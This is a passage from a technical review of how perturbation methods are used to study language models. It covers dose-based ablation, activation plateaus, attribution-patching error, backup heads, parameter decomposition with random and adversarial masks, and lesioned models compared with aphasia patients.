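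Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and treat the replacement as a dose that the researcher should choose. They gave four language models matched pairs of true and false statements and asked which were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. If such a neuron has activation *a*(*x*) on one statement and *a*(*x*′) on its partner, replacing *a*(*x*) with a value *v* gives a dose of:

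λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*))

Here *m* is the midpoint between the two activations. At λ = 1 the neuron's activation is unchanged, at λ = 0 it is the same for true and false statements, and at λ = −1 it is what it would be for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. This pushes the signal further towards "false" than a real false statement does, rather than removing it. Mean ablation can also fail to remove the signal. If the neuron outputs 2.1 on the true statement and 1.9 on the false one in another pair, and its average over all statements is 2.2, the dose on the true statement is +2, which doubles the signal.

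Ahmad and colleagues found that zero, mean and resample ablation give a different dose on every pair, sometimes outside the natural range from −1 to 1. They then varied the dose deliberately and measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the answer. Within the natural range, the contributions changed almost linearly with the dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, accounting for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Beyond full reversal, the response levelled off, so a dose well past that point would give a misleading slope. The results come from a single true-or-false task, but they show that graded changes within the natural range can reveal a regular relationship that a single ablation at an unknown dose would miss.

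## Small and partial perturbations in language models

Moving one influential neuron across its natural range can produce a regular, almost linear response. But a small change to a whole activation vector (the full list of numbers in the residual stream for one token) often barely changes a language model's output. This makes it harder to learn what a part does by disturbing it gently.

### Activation plateaus

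Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text and altered the residual stream at the last token, just before the model's second layer. Some tests started from the real activation, and others from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Heimersheim moved both kinds of vector by increasing amounts in random directions, either along a straight line or by rotating the vector without changing its length.

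The outcome was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the push. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. For real activations, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but random starting vectors showed no such plateau. A rotation of 40 degrees moves a vector by 2 sin 20°, or 0.68 times its own length, so the plateau includes fairly large changes.

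Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence as the measure. KL divergence is lowest when nothing changes, so in any smooth network it grows with the square of the push's size when the push is very small. But this applies equally to the random starting vectors, so it can't explain why only real activations had a plateau.

Heimersheim proposed error correction as the explanation. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere slightly. A network therefore needs some way to suppress small amounts of noise. Heimersheim also warned that the explanation might be trivial, since GPT-2 may behave strangely when it starts from an unnatural activation.

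Later work found similar behaviour in other settings. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions where small changes barely affect the output, with high sensitivity at their boundaries. The regions became more sharply defined with more training and in larger models, so the difficulty may be worse in the models that researchers most want to understand. *Activation plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) describes the same pattern along the path between the activations of two real inputs. Little changes downstream for most of the path, but there is a sudden shift somewhere in the middle.

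Plateaus can also be used to test whether an activation is natural. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found weaker plateaus around them than around real ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that real activations lie in distinct basins, regions that the model's layers pull nearby activations towards, which distinguishes them from synthetic activations with a similar distribution. A replacement value can therefore put the network in an abnormal state even if it has the right mean and spread.

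### Which directions matter

Heimersheim also found that pushing a real activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random vector. This suggested that small perturbations could identify the directions a model uses.

Daniel Lee (2024), working with Heimersheim, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation *x* to a target *y* is *y* − *x*, so moving a fraction *t* of the way gives:

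*x* + *t*(*y* − *x*) = (1 − *t*)*x* + *ty*

At *t* = 0.3, the perturbation shrinks the original activation to 70 per cent of its strength and adds a new direction. Its effect therefore doesn't show how much the new direction matters by itself.

Lee's improved baseline uses the difference between two random vectors that both have the mean and covariance of real activations, without subtracting the original activation. Lee compared this with the difference between two real activations from other inputs, perturbing the residual stream before the seventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers on about 2 million tokens. The real directions had only a slightly larger effect than the random ones. Heimersheim has since added a note expressing less confidence in the original result.

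Directions with no covariance matching had much less effect than either. Independent noise of equal strength on every unit is therefore a weak test for its size, because much of it falls in directions where real activations rarely vary. Direction still seems to matter. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated activations at constant length to separate direction from size, and describes models as more sensitive along some directions than others.

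### Why very small perturbations are uninformative

In Lee's experiment, two real activations were about 82 units apart on average. If they vary independently around a common mean, each is typically 82/√2, or about 58 units, from that mean. Noise with a tenth of the natural standard deviation would therefore move an activation by about 6 units. That is probably well inside the plateau, where moving along any direction, important or unimportant, has almost no effect on the output.

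Extrapolating from small effects can be misleading too. Lee replaced activations with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, then lengthened the reconstruction errors. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, the KL divergence stayed low until the errors reached a length of around 50, then rose steeply. Lee suspects that some of these autoencoders exploit directions outside the usual range of activations. A researcher who tested only lengths below 50 could conclude that the errors hardly matter.

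A perturbation's effect can persist inside the network even when the output stays flat. In Lee's experiments, small perturbations changed the last layer's activations in proportion to their size. Measuring later activations may therefore reveal effects that don't show in the output, although *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* notes that plateaus become more pronounced the farther the measurement is from the perturbation.

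A model can also respond to the noise itself. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) used prompts containing two copies of a sentence and perturbed the activations of only one copy. The paper speculates that models might track how far a perturbed sentence's activations are from those expected at that layer and token. If so, part of the response to noise is a reaction to abnormal activations and is little evidence of what the perturbed part normally does.

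Plateaus support one claim for mild perturbation, that it leaves the network working almost normally. But the same stability makes the result uninformative. The useful range probably begins near the edge of the plateau, and a researcher has to vary the perturbation strength to find it.

### Attribution patching as the limit of a small change

Gradients avoid the problem of detecting a tiny effect, because they give the slope of the output directly. Attribution patching uses this slope to estimate what would happen if a researcher replaced a component's activation *a* with its value *a*′ on another input:

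estimated effect = *g* · (*a*′ − *a*)

Here *g* is the gradient of the chosen score with respect to the activation. The expression is the first term of the Taylor expansion used earlier. Moving the activation a fraction *t* of the way to *a*′ and dividing the effect by *t* gives the same value in the limit as *t* shrinks to zero. Attribution patching therefore takes its direction from a natural input, but its step is infinitely small.

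Attribution patching is much faster than full patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 70-billion-parameter model processing a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, and full patching needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

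Attribution patching's estimates can be good enough to find a circuit without being accurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested the method on three tasks with known circuits. It recovered the circuits better overall than a slower search based on full patching, although one version of the slower search did better on one task. Yet in the task where they compared individual scores, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the full patching scores. The fitted line suggested that attribution patching made connections look about twice as important as they were. For the outliers they examined, the effect rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so estimating it from the initial slope exaggerated it.

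The method fails completely if the score is the KL divergence from the intact model. That score is at its minimum before any change, so every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues used scores such as the logit gap instead.

Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching can miss important components. One is saturated attention. If only one token's attention score *s* varies, a head's attention weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If *s* is 6 on the original input and −2 on the replacement, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is only −0.02.

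The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99, or 0.01, so the component looks a hundred times less important than it is.

Kramár and colleagues fixed the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For the second, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute estimates, so that the same two effects couldn't cancel every time. They recommend screening components with attribution patching, then running full patching on the highest-ranked ones. Full patching corrects any overestimates among those components, but a component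 whose effect was badly underestimated may never be fully patched.

### How large the error is

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution patching's error in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the curvature term, ½δᵀ*H*δ, where δ = *a*′ − *a* and *H* is the Hessian. A five-step version recalculates the slope and curvature at points between *a* and *a*′.

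The table gives some of their results. IOI is the name-completion task described earlier, and Greater-Than tests whether a model can produce a larger two-digit number.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | Not reported |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
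| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Curvature explains much of the error in some cases but less in factual recall, where five steps still left errors of 32 to 64 per cent across the five models tested. In Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the replacement was so far from the original that the one-step correction overshot and made the estimate worse.

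Neither a model's size nor a component's own curvature predicts well how much error results from using a small perturbation to estimate the effect of a large one. Most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimates with each neuron's own curvature, the error exceeded 750 per cent. A researcher therefore can't tell from a component alone whether the estimate will be accurate.

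Ranking components is easier than measuring their effects, but the rankings can also be wrong. Their correlation with the rankings from full patching (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang could have recognized that the original estimate was unreliable without patching the head, because the curvature term was 1.32 times as large as the estimate.

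Researchers can also measure the slope halfway to the replacement. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that an estimate from midpoint gradients came close to the true effect at the position where the model gives its answer. In the attention example above, the midpoint is *s* = 2, where the slope predicts a change of −0.84, close to the true −0.88. So a small perturbation can give an accurate estimate if the researcher first moves the network far enough from its starting point.

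### Self-repair

Both small perturbations and single removals can miss a component if others compensate for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) studied this in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Removing the three primary name mover heads lowers the logit gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

As with the smooth OR gate described earlier, testing the intact network may not find a backup head. A fully dormant backup gives exactly the same results as an irrelevant head while the primary heads are working, because it carries the signal only once they are gone.

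Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three primary heads. They scored the head by how much its effect had grown:

growth = (effect of removing the head after removing the primary heads) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

They measured each effect as the squared size of the change in the model's logits, weighted by the intact model's output probabilities. They then ranked the other 141 heads and checked whether the eight known backups came near the top. They scored the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

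The researchers repeated the test with four replacement rules. Under the Gaussian rule, they drew a random activation with the head's usual mean and standard deviation in each dimension.

| Replacement | Single ablation | Growth after removing the primary heads |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Removing the primary heads first mattered more for finding these backups than the choice of replacement value. The smallest gain from removing them first was 0.22, while the largest difference between replacement rules was 0.15. The Gaussian rule replaces the whole activation rather than adding a little noise to it, so its result doesn't show that mild noise works.

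The backup effect depended on which three heads were removed, not just on how much their removal disturbed the model. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth and in how much their removal harmed the task and shifted the output. Removing these sets instead of the primary heads gave an average score of only 0.40.

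Gradients also worked much better when the researchers compared the model before and after removing the primary heads. Attribution patching scored 0.650 in the intact model and 0.767 after the removal, but the difference between the two estimates scored 0.911. The correction for cancellation raised this to 0.938, almost as high as zero ablation. An infinitely small perturbation of each head was therefore nearly as good as removing it, once the researchers had made one large removal elsewhere.

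Some of the apparent repair was a side effect of how transformers rescale their activations at each layer, since removing one head changes the scale of the signals that follow. Holding this scaling at its original value raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983, because it suppressed growth in heads that were not backups.

To test whether the selected heads carried out the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, which prevented them from compensating. The logit gap fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. But only four of the eight selected heads were known backups, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee that the list contains only backups.

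To use the method, a researcher must also know which components to remove first. Across four types of circuit, its scores correlated only weakly with directly measured repair, with an average correlation of 0.12. The method also identifies what a head can do after damage, which may be quite different from what the head normally does.

### Training under random partial removal

All these methods take the parts as given, usually attention heads or neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead uses random partial removal to find the parts. It splits each of a network's weight matrices into a sum of pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another.

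For every input, a small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance *g* of each subcomponent, from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (it must stay intact). The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* is uniform between 0 and 1

The mask is therefore uniform between *g* and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent always keeps its full strength. If *g* is 0.6, it keeps between 60 and 100 per cent, and if *g* is 0, it keeps between 0 and 100 per cent.

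Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances so that the masked network gives nearly the same output as the original. A penalty keeps the importances low, since otherwise the auxiliary network could set them all to 1 and nothing would be removed. Other loss terms keep the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

Random masks can expose errors that removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would miss. Suppose two subcomponents add +5 and −5 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. With independent random masks, the output changes by 5(*m*₁ − *m*₂), whose mean square is 25/6, about 4.2. The training loss would penalise this change, pushing the method to treat the two subcomponents as important or to divide the weights differently.

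Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms, including in two networks where an earlier gradient-based method had performed poorly. This is good evidence that random partial removal can identify real parts, at least in networks of that size.

### What random masks miss

Some of the same researchers later applied the approach to a complete language model and found that random masks weren't enough. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that random sampling tests how well a decomposition works on average, but the method's definition of an unimportant subcomponent requires the decomposition to work for every permitted combination of masks. A combination that breaks the model may be so rare that random sampling never finds it.

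For example, suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change the output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. Under random masks, these effects largely cancel, and the total change has a standard deviation of only about 0.29. But removing all the subcomponents that lower the output and keeping the rest changes it by 50.

Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore trains on two kinds of mask. Some are random, and an optimisation algorithm chooses the others to make the masked model's output as different as possible from the original. The researchers applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, and on average 205 of them were important for any one token.

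Random masks raised this model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84, compared with 2.94 when the researchers completely removed every subcomponent with an importance of zero. Although the masks were partial, the total perturbation was not mild, since they reduced roughly 9,800 subcomponents to half strength on average. The model could tolerate this because training had selected subcomponents for that purpose, so the result doesn't show that language models withstand random damage in general.

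Adversarial masks did far more harm, and the harm grew as the algorithm had more steps to search for them:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 320 steps, the masked model's predictions had almost nothing in common with the original's, although the algorithm could fully remove only subcomponents the method had labelled unimportant. If the researchers had relied on random masks, they would have greatly overestimated how robust the decomposition was.

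However, requiring a decomposition to survive every possible mask would be too strict. In the example with 10,000 small effects, the subcomponents may be doing nothing useful on that input, and the large change may appear only because the masks line up their noise. To make such noise harder to exploit, Bushnaq and colleagues required the algorithm to use the same masks for a whole batch of text. A combination of masks that exploits noise on one sentence is unlikely to work on many others, while a real flaw in the decomposition should show up repeatedly.

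They have no definite rule for how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals a researcher would realistically make. For instance, someone trying to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects. Those removals are very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated sentence, but they could easily expose a subcomponent that the method had wrongly labelled unimportant for that sentence.

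## Damaged language models compared with people with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Someone with aphasia may call a butterfly a "moth", produce a word that doesn't exist, or say nothing at all. In 2026 several research groups damaged language models and compared the models' errors with patients' errors, as psychologists had done decades earlier with much smaller networks.

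Researchers can compare adding noise with removing parts of a model by checking which produces errors more like those of people with aphasia. They can do this without first knowing how the model works. But a method that makes a model fail like a stroke patient imitates the effects of brain damage, and may still reveal little about what each part does when the whole model is working.

### Picture naming under noise

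Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, which connects an image encoder to a 40-layer language model with about 13 billion parameters. The intact model correctly named 158 of the 175 pictures in a clinical test, the Philadelphia Naming Test. The researchers tested the damaged model on only those 158, so that any errors would come from the damage, and scaled the results up to 175.

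They added noise to one layer of the language model at a time. They chose between 10 and 100 per cent of that layer's 5,120 units at random and multiplied every weight belonging to those units by 1 + ε, with σ between 1.1 and 2.0. This gave 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion and noise strength. They ran each with 50 random seeds, which determined the choice of units and the noise on each weight.

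A separate neural network sorted the answers into seven categories, and its choices matched those of human experts on 89 per cent of a set of test answers. The table shows the categories and the average results of the 278 patients in the study.

| Response | Example for a butterfly | Average per patient, out of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | 82.7 |
| Semantic error (related meaning) | moth | 7.3 |
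| Formal error (similar sound) | buttercup | 20.3 |
| Mixed error (related meaning and similar sound) | dragonfly | 1.6 |
| Unrelated word | table | 10.7 |
| Neologism (not a real word) | flitterfly | 14.0 |
| No response | silence, or a description | 38.4 |

For each patient, the researchers searched for the damaged model with the most similar error counts. A category matched if the two counts differed by no more than twice the standard deviation found when the same people retook the test. This tolerance was about 23 responses for neologisms. The average patient produced only 14, so a model that produced none would match that patient in this category.

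The best damaged model matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8 per cent of patients, and all seven for 79.5 per cent. Much of this success came from searching many settings and seeds. A single random setting matched at least six categories for 13.4 per cent of patients, and the best of five did so for 34.9 per cent. Searching all 4,000 settings with one seed raised the figure to 90.9 per cent on average, and choosing the best seed as well raised it to 97.8 per cent. When the researchers kept each patient's best setting but took the median result over the 50 seeds, the figure fell to 55.8 per cent.

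Search alone can't explain the resemblance between the model's errors and the patients'. Five artificial error profiles, with realistic counts in each category, matched six categories for 25.8 per cent of patients, compared with 34.9 per cent for five real profiles. The clearest failure was in formal errors, which reached about 8 per cent of responses at the model's most susceptible layer but averaged 38 per cent in patients who mainly made this kind of error. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model does not index its vocabulary by sound.

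### Noise compared with two kinds of removal

In a supplement, Yang and colleagues compared noise with two other methods, which they call "ablation" and "zero", on an earlier group of 81 patients. They report two sets of results that differ considerably.

| Patients matched | Noise (10 seeds) | "Ablation" (6 seeds) | "Zero" (9 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least six categories, usual tolerance | 99.9% | 84.6% | 91.1% |
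| All seven, usual tolerance | 64.3% | 44.9% | 35.5% |
| Reported as at least six, tolerance not stated | 80.7% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| At least six, recalculated from the same data | 56.2% | 39.5% | 18.9% |
| All seven, tolerance not stated | 36.5% | 26.5% | 6.7% |

The recalculated row corrects what appears to be a mistake in the supplement, where the totals for at least six matching categories include patients who matched in only five. With noise, an average of 29.6 patients matched in all seven categories, 15.9 in exactly six and 19.9 in exactly five. The total for at least six is therefore 45.5 patients, or 56.2 per cent. The reported figure of 80.7 per cent is 65.4 patients, which includes those who matched in five. The totals for the other two methods contain the same error.

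This widens the gap between the two sets of results. The second set most likely used a stricter tolerance, which would explain both the gap and why matches in all seven categories fell from 64.3 to 36.5 per cent for noise. The mislabelled total cannot explain that fall.

The figure of 99.9 per cent can't be a simple average over the ten seeds. Yang and colleagues report that noise matched between 74 and 81 patients, depending on the seed. If one seed matched only 74, the average would be 80.3 patients, or 99.1 per cent, even if the other nine matched all 81.

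Noise ranks first in every row, so its advantage doesn't depend on which set is right. The order of the two removal methods does depend on it, because "zero" ranks above "ablation" in the top row and below it in all the others. Yang and colleagues, however, say that the ranking is the same in both sets.

### What else could explain the advantage

The difference between the "ablation" and "zero" results is hard to explain. According to Yang and colleagues, ablation takes the chosen weights out of the computation, while the zero method leaves them in place with a value of zero. Either way, the weights add nothing to a sum. If the two methods removed the same units, they should therefore have given the same answers, unless taking units out also changed how the layer rescaled its activations.

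Yet the two methods differ by 20.6 percentage points in the recalculated row, more than the 16.7 points between noise and "ablation". Evidently, something other than the kind of damage, such as the code or which units were removed, can change the results as much as switching from removal to noise. Results for "zero" also varied widely with the seed, from 48 to 81 matched patients.

The unequal numbers of seeds matter less if the figures are averages, because fewer seeds make an average less precise but not systematically lower. But if the researchers selected the best seed at any stage, noise had an advantage because they had ten noise seeds to choose from.

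The unequal number of settings is a more serious problem. The researchers varied the strength of the noise over 11 levels in this comparison, giving 4,400 combinations with the 40 layers and ten proportions. A weight set to zero has no strength to vary, so removal has only 400. Yang and colleagues say that all three methods shared the same parameters, including the noise level, but for removal a different noise level could at most mean a fresh random choice of units. In the main study, the share of patients matched more than doubled when the number of random settings rose from one to five. The advantage of noise could therefore come partly from having more chances to match.

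A fairer test would give each method the same number of distinct settings, for example by fixing σ at one value or by removing units in steps of 1 per cent instead of 10.

### Noise that is larger than removal

For an individual weight, noise was generally no milder than removal, although Yang and colleagues make it sound milder by describing noise as graded degradation and removal as complete silencing. Zeroing changes a weight *w* by its own size. Multiplicative noise changes it by *w*ε, which has a root-mean-square size of σ|*w*|, or 1.1 to 2.0 times the size of the weight. Unlike zeroing, noise can also turn excitation into inhibition, because it reverses the sign of a weight whenever ε is below −1. This happens to 18 per cent of the affected weights at σ = 1.1 and 31 per cent at σ = 2.0.

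The effect on a unit depends on how its inputs combine. Suppose a unit computes *S* = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ and the damage affects all of its incoming weights:

mean squared error from zeroing = *S*²

mean squared error from noise = σ² Σ*w*ᵢ²*a*ᵢ²

Noise changes a sum much more than zeroing the weights does when the inputs' contributions nearly cancel, and much less when many contributions have the same sign. If four inputs contribute 3, −2, 1 and −1, their sum is 1, so zeroing the weights changes it by 1. Noise with σ = 1.1 changes it by 1.1 × √15, or about 4.3, in root-mean-square terms. But if 5,120 inputs contribute equally and with the same sign, even noise with σ = 2 changes the sum by only about 3 per cent, while zeroing removes it entirely.

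In a transformer, removing a layer can also be less disruptive than adding strong noise to it. A layer whose weights are all zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so later layers still receive everything already in it, whereas strong noise in the weights makes the layer add a large, arbitrary signal that later layers have to process.

Some evidence suggests that ablation can do too little damage to cause noticeable errors. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found no detectable symptoms when they ablated a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, so they had to damage several layers at once. LLaVA's language model is larger still. Zeroing may therefore have matched fewer of Yang and colleagues' patients because it impaired the model too little to resemble the severe cases. Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite, that zeroing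 produces more extreme error profiles, but they infer this from the number of categories that matched. Error counts for each method would show which explanation is right.

In either case, the comparison isn't evidence for mild perturbation. The noise was random, and the researchers could adjust its strength, but even the weakest noise they used was a large perturbation.

### Errors on the same pictures

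A model could match the patients' number of each kind of error but fail on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, with the same model and the same kind of noise. They used results from 88 patients over 1,007 test sessions, and counted invented words that sound like the target ("nonwords") separately from other neologisms, which gave eight categories.

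For six of the eight response types, the model tended to give the response often on the same pictures as patients did, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. There was no clear relationship for formal errors (0.11) or neologisms (0.08). The researchers had predicted this for both, because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word.

The damaged model most resembled people with aphasia when the damage was heavy. For correct answers, the correlation was 0.13 in the undamaged model and peaked at 0.57 with noise of σ = 1.8 on 90 per cent of a layer's units. Some increase was inevitable, because an intact model that names nearly every picture correctly leaves little variation to correlate.

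The patients and the damaged model also made different errors on the same pictures. On 45 pictures, the patients' most common error was a nonword, a formal error or a neologism. The model's most common error on all 45 was to give no response.

Yang and colleagues chose multiplicative noise because, they say, it preserves the statistical structure of the weights while making their signal less reliable, its strength can be varied continuously, and it can be applied to one layer at a time. They expected dropout to have irregular effects and zeroing to cause catastrophic failure, but left tests of the alternatives to future work.

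Being able to vary the noise strength continuously is an advantage for measuring a dose-response curve. Ablation can also target one layer, as the July study did by removing units one layer at a time. The claim about statistical structure is doubtful at these strengths. If the weights average about zero, multiplying them by 1 + ε increases their standard deviation by a factor of √(1 + σ²), which is 1.5 at σ = 1.1 and 2.2 at σ = 2.0.

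The researchers also compare the noise to an influential model of aphasia in which all connections become weaker. But noise leaves the average value of each connection unchanged and increases its typical size. Scaling every weight down would match that model more closely.

The result also depended on the software. When the researchers ran the same LLaVA model through a second program, written to handle several kinds of model, the number of categories in agreement fell from six to one or two. Damaged models in that program mostly answered with unrelated words. Yang and colleagues conclude that they can't compare categories across the two programs. A small difference in implementation might also explain the gap between "ablation" and "zero", two methods that should be equivalent.

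### Finding the damage from the errors

Lesion experiments are most informative when damage in different places causes different errors. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, tested whether this happens by training a neural network to infer from a damaged model's answers which layer was damaged, what proportion of units was affected and how strong the noise was.

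The network could estimate the proportion and the strength, but could identify the layer only roughly. Yet applying the estimated settings to a fresh copy of LLaVA reproduced the original behaviour in 81.4 per cent of cases. Damage to different layers can therefore cause nearly the same errors. Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with redundancy between layers.

In the July study, one patient's errors matched those of two differently damaged models, one with weak noise on 10 per cent of layer 10 and the other with stronger noise on 30 per cent of layer 34. The choice of units within a layer made little difference. When Yang and colleagues restricted the noise to the units that responded most during picture naming, the typical setting matched 58.3 per cent of patients, compared with 59.4 per cent when they chose from all units.

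They count the low variation between seeds as a point in favour of noise, because the results are reproducible. But it is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know what particular units do. If damage to any large random set of units produces the same errors, the researcher can't use those errors to tell how the units differ in function. The wide variation under the "zero" method may partly reflect real differences between units, though it could also come from the unexplained differences in implementation.

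### Silencing a part or scrambling it

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) were more selective about which components they damaged. They wanted to imitate Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained copies of two models on transcripts from patients of each type and ranked the models' components by how much each contributed to that training.

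They describe two ways to damage the highest-ranked components. Silencing sets a component's output to zero. Scrambling replaces its weights with random values of the size that a network typically has before training:

new weight = a random value between −*r* and *r*, where *r* = √(6/(*n*ᵢₙ + *n*ₒᵤₜ))

Here *n*ᵢₙ and *n*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Both methods erase what the component has learned, but a scrambled component still responds to its input and sends a meaningless signal to the rest of the network, while a silenced one contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues consider scrambling a useful counterpart to silencing because damaged brain tissue can remain active while working badly.

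Wang and colleagues could have directly tested whether abnormal activity does more harm than missing activity, but they plot clinical test scores only for scrambling. Their results therefore don't show which method resembles aphasia more closely.

Their results show that the choice of components can matter. As they scrambled more components, up to 2 per cent of the total, scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test fell further with the selected components than with the same number of random ones. Asked "How are you today?", a model with scrambled Broca-linked components answered only "Yes", while the same model with random damage replied that it was doing well. The contrast with the picture-naming study may be due to the size of the lesions, since strong noise on most of a layer may hide differences between components that can appear when only 2 per cent of a model's components are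 scrambled.

### Controlling for the size of the damage

Damage to two parts of a network may cause different symptoms only because one lesion was more severe. Roll and colleagues tried to rule this out in five language models with about 1 billion parameters each. They zeroed a random 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights in one weight matrix of one layer, and had another language model check the output for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

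Damage to the MLPs caused at least one symptom in 59.4 per cent of responses, compared with 56.8 per cent for damage to attention. MLP damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and on errors that resemble mistakes of sound. This difference in symptoms remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, or outputs of similar length. They acknowledge that these controls don't perfectly match the two kinds of lesion for severity in every model and layer.

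Zeroing the whole matrix separated the two kinds of component more clearly than partial damage did. The distance between their symptom profiles was 8.1 percentage points after zeroing and 3.7 points across all levels of damage, though the 8.1-point estimate is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.5).

Replacing weights with their average value gave results similar to zeroing them. Zeroing was more extreme than averaging and the researchers' controls for the size of the disturbance, but the distribution of symptoms was similar. In this comparison, at least, the choice of replacement seems to have affected the amount of damage more than the type.

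The models' symptoms were mostly unlike those of patients. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4 per cent of the models' responses and 10.9 per cent of the human samples, while difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3 per cent and 22.2 per cent. A sixth of the human samples came from people without aphasia. In a subset that human experts scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model responses did.

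Yang and colleagues' picture-naming study used noise and found a closer resemblance to people with aphasia than Roll and colleagues found with removal. Noise may not explain the difference, because the studies also differed in their models, tasks and scoring. Yang and colleagues searched thousands of damaged models for the best match to each patient, while Roll and colleagues compared average symptoms across all their lesions. A search on that scale might have found close matches among Roll and colleagues' models too.

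Roll and colleagues accept that removing weights can put a model in a state it never encountered in training. They therefore treat the model's symptoms as the result of a controlled stress test, not as evidence of what the damaged component normally does.

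## Temporary inactivation and permanent lesions in animals

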